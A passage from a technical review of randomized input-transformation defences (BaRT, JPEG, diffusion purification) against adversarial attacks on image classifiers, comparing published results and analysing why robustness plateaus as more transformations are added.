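|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random crop | 78.5% | 80.4% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-50, crop and JPEG | 78.5% | 78.3% | 66.7% |
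| EfficientNet-B2, random crop | 85.8% | 85.2% | 71.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2, crop and JPEG | 85.8% | 80.3% | 73.7% |

The clean accuracies are impressive, but the attacks were not adapted to the defence. Random cropping without retraining had done well against such attacks in 2017, then failed completely against EOT a year later. Adding JPEG compression to the crop made little difference to robustness. Accuracy on adversarial images fell by one point on one network and rose by two on the other, while clean accuracy fell on both.

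On ImageNet, BaRT's clean accuracy was higher on a retrained ResNet-50 than on a similar network that had apparently not been retrained. This suggests that retraining reduced BaRT's loss of clean accuracy, although Rounds and colleagues suspect that retraining caused it.

They also observe that averaging is pointless if the network gives the same output for every transformed copy, which is close to Gao and colleagues' starting point. A defender who skips retraining has to choose transformations the network already tolerates, and those are the least likely to disturb an attack.

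*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested light JPEG compression and Gaussian noise as defences for an AI agent that reads web-shop pages. On 60 pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

Diffusion purification also leaves the classifier unchanged. It adds noise to the image, then reconstructs a clean-looking picture with a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. Gao and colleagues expected their argument to apply, because the noise reduces invariance and the reconstruction restores it. They also suspected that the tests of DiffPure, the best-known version, were too weak. DiffPure's designers had reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which *ADBM* (2024) lowered to 45.83% with full gradients and more steps. *DiffBreak*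 (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) corrected further errors in the gradients. Accuracy fell to 39.45% with a majority vote over ten runs, and to 17.19% if a single wrong answer in the ten runs counted as a failure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* reports that accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% when the attacker knew the exact random draw. No real attacker would know that, but the size of the drop suggests that much of the protection came from the randomness and not from cleaning the image. Papers on newer purifiers report much better results. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) combines reconstructions at several noise levels and reaches about 88% against PGD with EOT, using a classifier trained only on clean images. That attack took 20 steps and approximated the gradient. Against AutoAttack with the full gradient, on 128 images, one version of the method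 fell to 71.09%, while another that also uses a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.50%.

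## Possible causes of the plateau, compared across the experiments

The table below collects the conflicting results of experiments that varied the number of transformations. The most recent experiment is in *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026), whose defence protects a classifier from attacks that make it waste computing time, not from attacks that cause wrong answers. The table omits Guo and colleagues' 2017 combination, which averaged the predictions from separate transformations instead of applying them in sequence. An "unaware" attacker does not know about the defence.

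| Experiment | Dataset | Transformations | Retrained | Attacker | Result as the number rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, 2017 | ImageNet | k = 2, 3 | No | Unaware | Up 1 to 4 points (FGSM), level (Carlini–Wagner) |
| Raff and colleagues, 2019 | ImageNet | k = 5, 10 | Yes | White-box, trained stand-ins | Up, 16% to 36% |
| Mahmood and colleagues, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | k = 1, 4, 7, 10 | Yes | Black-box, substitute model | Level or up to k = 4, then down |
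| Mahmood and colleagues, 2020 | Fashion-MNIST | k = 1, 4, 6, 8 | Yes | Black-box, substitute model | Up to k = 4 or 6, then level or slightly down |
| Rounds and colleagues, 2021 | Ten ImageNet classes | k = 1, 2 | No | Unaware | Down 1 point on one network, up 2 on another |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022 | Imagenette | K = 21, 25 | Yes | White-box, mostly exact gradients | Level, 26% and 25% |
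| Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022 | Imagenette | One group, six groups | Yes | White-box, 200 steps | Up, from at most 8% to 60% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | Several values of k | Yes, and retuned for each k | White-box | Generally up |
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Imagenette | k = 1 to 6 | Before and after | White-box, no EOT | After retraining, almost no robustness at any k |
| Rathbun and colleagues, 2022 | CIFAR-10 | k = 1, 5, 10 | Probably | White-box, 10 steps | Up, 3% to 15% to 44% |
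| Rathbun and colleagues, 2022 | Tiny ImageNet | k = 1, 5 | Probably | White-box | Up, 2% to 11% |
| Guesmi and Shafique, 2025 | ImageNet | k = 5, 10 | Apparently not | Unaware | Slightly up (PGD), mixed (AutoAttack) |
| Goyal and colleagues, 2026 | ImageNet | k = 1, 3 | No | Unaware | Attack success down, from 15–32% to 7.5% |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable because the networks, budgets and attacks differ, but the direction of the result can be compared in a few cases. Mahmood and colleagues used the same method on both datasets, so the difference between their two rows probably comes mostly from the images and the networks. Rathbun and colleagues also tested BaRT on CIFAR-10 at k = 1 and k = 10, as Mahmood and colleagues did, but with different networks and attacks. The ImageNet tests of 2019 and 2025 used the same two lengths, but only the 2019 test had a retrained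 network and an attacker who knew about the defence.

Longer sequences clearly lowered accuracy only in the black-box test on CIFAR-10. In white-box tests, accuracy usually rose with sequence length. A good explanation of the plateau should account for both results.

### Transformations that undo one another

One transformation may undo part of another. Gao and colleagues say in their appendix that a wider range of transformations typically makes a defence more effective, but that reducing colour precision may weaken the other transformations. They did not measure this because comparing more randomness with less was outside the aim of their study.

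Suppose the defence adds noise and then rounds each pixel to a multiple of 32, about the coarsest rounding in their version of BaRT. The table shows what happens to two pixels, originally 100 and 110, under three random draws of noise.

| Noise | First pixel with noise | After rounding | Second pixel with noise | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 94 | 96 | 104 | 96 |
| +5 | 105 | 96 | 115 | 128 |
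| +9 | 109 | 96 | 119 | 128 |

Rounding removes all the noise from the first pixel. The second pixel lies close to a rounding boundary, so rounding widens its range from 15 units to 32. Rounding therefore concentrates the noise in fewer pixels. If the defence rounds first and then adds noise, all the noise remains.

This pair of transformations probably matters little in practice. Gao and colleagues draw the number of colour bins at random between 8 and 200, and only about 4% of draws make the bins wider than 16 units. Noise followed by denoising is a more plausible problem. A median filter, for instance, removes most of the isolated white specks that salt noise adds.

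Such pairs also become more common as sequences get longer. If BaRT takes at most one transformation from each of its ten groups, and picks the groups with equal probability, a sequence of five contains both noise and denoising 22% of the time, and a sequence of ten always contains both. Denoising comes after noise in half of these cases, so the share of images on which it can undo the noise rises from 11% to 50%.

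The experiments offer little support for interference as the main cause of the plateau. In Goyal and colleagues' test, random resizing, a median filter and JPEG compression worked better together than any did alone, although filtering and compression both remove fine detail. All six orders gave similar results. On Imagenette, mixing transformations from six groups did much better than using one group, at least against a short attack. These results don't rule out interference in sequences of ten transformations. None of these studies removed one transformation at a time from a long sequence and retrained after each removal, which would test for interference directly.

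### Fewer correct answers to protect

An image that the defended classifier gets wrong without an attack usually stays wrong under attack, so clean accuracy limits adversarial accuracy. Each extra transformation may help a larger share of the correct answers survive an attack, but it may also lower clean accuracy.

An invented example shows how this can produce a peak. Suppose that each transformation removes 4% of the remaining correct answers, and that the share of correct answers surviving an attack rises towards 50%:

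$$A(k) = \underbrace{0.95 \times 0.96^{k}}_{\text{clean accuracy}} \times \underbrace{0.5\,(1-0.7^{k})}_{\text{survival under attack}}$$

| k | Clean accuracy | Survival under attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 15.0% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 80.7% | 38.0% | 30.7% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 44.1% | 32.8% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 48.6% | 30.7% |
| 14 | 53.6% | 49.7% | 26.6% |

Adversarial accuracy peaks at six transformations and is no higher with ten than with four. The attack success rate keeps falling as transformations are added, so a researcher who reported only that measure would see no peak.

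Mahmood and colleagues' query-free attack provides a fairly well-controlled test of this explanation on real images. The attacker never uses the defence, so the attack is the same for every sequence length. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack here nearly matches clean accuracy, which suggests that the researchers did not first discard images the classifier got wrong. The last column below divides accuracy under PGD by clean accuracy.

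| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 92.8% | 45.5% | 49% |
| | 1 | 85.7% | 60.8% | 71% |
| | 4 | 75.1% | 55.6% | 74% |
| | 7 | 61.1% | 47.6% | 78% |
| | 10 | 48.7% | 41.4% | 85% |
| Fashion-MNIST | No defence | 93.6% | 37.4% | 40% |
| | 1 | 90.4% | 53.3% | 59% |
| | 4 | 82.9% | 52.4% | 63% |
| | 6 | 78.2% | 50.7% | 65% |
| | 8 | 71.4% | 46.6% | 65% |

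On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy is enough to explain the decline. With ten transformations, clean accuracy is only 48.7%, so even a defence that stopped every attack would score below the 60.8% that a single transformation kept under attack. With seven transformations, such a defence would only match that 60.8%.

The ratio rose with sequence length on CIFAR-10, so longer sequences seemed to protect a larger share of the correct answers. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because a classifier that guessed at random would have a ratio of 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio barely changed after four transformations. Adding more reduced clean accuracy with almost no benefit, so interference remains a possible cause on that dataset.

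This explanation also fits the rise in Rathbun and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10. Between k = 1 and k = 10, each extra transformation removed about 0.7% of their network's remaining correct answers, compared with about 6% for Mahmood and colleagues' network. In the invented example, changing the 4% to 6% moves the peak from six transformations to five, while changing it to 0.7% moves the peak to eleven, so a test that stopped at ten would show only a rise.

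However, falling clean accuracy cannot explain why enlarging the pool from 21 to 25 transformations had no measurable effect on Imagenette. Sitawarin and colleagues kept the sequence length at ten in that comparison, and clean accuracy was about the same with both pools.

### Lost detail and network capacity

Clean accuracy fell much further in one CIFAR-10 experiment than in the other. The transformations may have destroyed the information needed to recognise the image, or the network may have failed to learn to use the information that remained.

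Small images have less detail to lose, and BaRT's strong transformations make this problem worse. In Gao and colleagues' version, the median filter can be up to 14 pixels wide, almost half the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Mahmood and colleagues' list of the changes they made to BaRT for small images does not include smaller filters.

Their test of random resizing and padding measures the damage separately. On CIFAR-10, this defence shrinks each 32-pixel-wide image to between 19 and 25 pixels wide, which leaves 35% to 61% of the original number of pixels. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 93% to about 71%, but recovered to about 83% when an extra classifier predicted the label from the network's outputs over many random runs. At least half of the lost accuracy was recoverable, so the shrinking had not destroyed all the information needed to classify those images.

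Image size alone does not predict the loss in accuracy, though. Fashion-MNIST images are slightly smaller than CIFAR-10 images, yet four transformations lowered clean accuracy by 11 points on Fashion-MNIST and 18 on CIFAR-10. Clothes have simple outlines that may survive blurring better than an animal's face. The Fashion-MNIST version of BaRT also left out the colour transformations.

The comparison with Rathbun and colleagues is stronger evidence that the network matters. Their large pretrained network still classified 92.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly after ten transformations. Unless they used much milder settings than Mahmood and colleagues, most of the transformed images must still have contained enough information to identify them. The larger network and larger training set could both have helped, and this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

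The smaller network had more than enough capacity to memorise its training images, and largely did so when Mahmood and colleagues first retrained it. From their description, they seem to have transformed each image once and reused the result in every epoch. If so, the network could have learned those 50,000 distorted images without learning to handle distortion in general. The training method may therefore partly explain the low accuracy with long sequences of transformations.

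Sitawarin and colleagues' results support this. They trained their final defences on four random versions of each image at a time, which improved both clean and adversarial accuracy. Using more than four made no significant difference. A test of sequence length that uses too few transformed copies would put long sequences at a disadvantage, because they produce more varied images.

Results on photographs also give some evidence about the effect of network size. Goyal and colleagues applied the same three transformations to the inputs of two vision transformers, without retraining either. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 83.5% to 76.5% on the larger network, DeiT-Small, and from 79.0% to 67.4% on DeiT-Tiny, which needs about a quarter of the computation. The smaller network lost almost five points more. With only 500 test images, this is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the CIFAR-10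 comparison. If larger networks tolerate stronger transformations, the sequence length at which accuracy peaks depends on both the network and the dataset, and a better network could change it.

A larger network could also raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the transformations. Mahmood and colleagues cite evidence that complex networks resist transferred attacks better, but leave open how much this could improve a defence. To isolate the effect of capacity on the plateau, researchers would need to test several network sizes at every sequence length, including zero.

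### Protection lost through retraining

Retraining makes the network less sensitive to the transformations. This explains Gao and colleagues' flat result on Imagenette well, but it explains the other experiments' results less well.

Retraining would make accuracy level off as sequences get longer only if it cancelled a larger share of the protection from long sequences than from short ones. BaRT's training should do the opposite, because the network learns from images with at most five transformations and so should be less used to ten. This mismatch could explain some of the rise on ImageNet between k = 5 and k = 10, although NVIDIA reports identical clean accuracies for the two lengths, which show no sign of it.

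Results can also plateau without retraining, as they did in Rounds and colleagues' test and, apparently, in Guesmi and Shafique's. Both tests are weak evidence about robustness because neither attacker knew about the defence.

Retraining may also have affected the black-box results. In the test without queries, almost all the improvement came between the undefended network and k = 1, where accuracy under PGD rose by 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Fashion-MNIST. Every longer sequence did worse than k = 1. Unlike the later steps, the first step replaces the original network with a retrained one as well as adding a transformation.

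Replacing the undefended network with a retrained one could by itself make transferred attacks less effective. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this as one reason why BaRT did better than random resizing and padding, which leaves the undefended network's convolutional layers almost unchanged. In 2017, the same effect made quilting look more robust than it was.

Mahmood and colleagues do not report results for the retrained network with no transformations, which would separate the effect of retraining from the effect of the transformations. The test would be fair because BaRT's training includes some untransformed images. If the network did as well at k = 0 as at k = 1, the transformations would have added nothing in this experiment, and the apparent plateau would come from the choice of baseline.

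### Weak attacks

A rise in accuracy may show only that the attack was still improving when the experiment stopped. Most white-box comparisons used the same number of attack steps for short and long sequences of transformations, although longer sequences tend to make gradients noisier. In the 2019 test, the errors of the trained stand-ins also added up as the sequence grew.

An attack tuned for five transformations may be badly tuned for ten, so a fair comparison would tune momentum and step size, as well as the number of steps, separately for each number of transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues found that the best momentum depends partly on the number and types of transformations. When Gao and colleagues attacked a defence that adds Gaussian noise, PGD with one draw per step worked better with small steps, while PGD that averaged over several draws worked better with larger ones. They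 suggest that an attacker with less noisy gradients can safely take larger steps.

A plateau can be just as misleading. If an attack leaves 40% accuracy at both k = 5 and k = 10, the best possible attack might leave 10% and 20%, or 0% at both. The attack without queries is an extreme case because it is not adapted to the weaknesses of any sequence length, although treating every length identically does make the comparison clean.

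The strength of the attack can determine which sequence looks better. In the invented example below, the short sequence has a clean accuracy of 90% and the long one 60%.

| Attack | Correct answers overturned, short | Correct answers overturned, long | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 10% | 72% | 54% |
| Strong | 70% | 40% | 27% | 36% |
| Nearly complete | 99% | 98% | 0.9% | 1.2% |

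Under the weak attack, the classifier is more accurate with the short sequence because the transformations cause most of the errors. Under the strong attack, it is more accurate with the long sequence. When an attack almost always succeeds, accuracy is so low that the length of the sequence hardly matters.

The black-box results on CIFAR-10 fit the first part of this pattern. In the test without queries, k = 1 beat k = 10 by 19 points under PGD but by only 11 under MIM, the stronger attack. When the attacker could query the defence, k = 1 led by less than two points under MIM, although that test seems to have used only images that the classifier got right. k = 10 did far better than k = 1 under Rathbun and colleagues' white-box attack, on a network that handled long sequences much better. Gao and colleagues' attack on retrained networks is at the far end of the pattern and left almost no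 robustness to compare.

Weak attacks therefore explain the conflict between the rows better than any property of the transformations does, though the loss of clean accuracy also contributes. The comparisons do not show which sequence length would be best against the strongest possible attack, because none of them used an attack that had clearly converged at every length.

Designers still use randomness mainly to make attacks take more work. Goyal and colleagues defend vision transformers that save computation by ignoring unimportant parts of an image. The attack adds a perturbation of up to 8/255 that makes the network keep more of those parts. Their defence uses three transformations, of which only the resizing is random. On DeiT-Small, the attack cancelled 60.6% of the saved computation without the defence and 7.5% with it.

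Their choice of strength repeats the trade-off found with BaRT:

| Setting | Resizing | Median filter | JPEG quality | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.95 to 1.05 | 3 × 3 | 90 | 79.1% | 12.1% |
| Balanced | 0.90 to 1.10 | 3 × 3 | 75 | 76.5% | 7.5% |
| Strong | 0.70 to 1.30 | 7 × 7 | 30 | 51.4% | 2.3% |

Moving from the mild setting to the strong one cuts attack success by about 10 points and clean accuracy by almost 28. Goyal and colleagues chose the balanced setting and, citing BaRT, warn that too much randomness harms clean accuracy.

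They expect an attacker who knows about the defence to need EOT, which would slow the attack, and expect JPEG's rounding to obstruct the gradients. They did not test such an attack. Both obstacles have proved small in attacks on ordinary classifiers. Attacks that target computing time may be harder to adapt because their goal is different, but the 7.5% was measured against an attacker who did not try to adapt to the defence.
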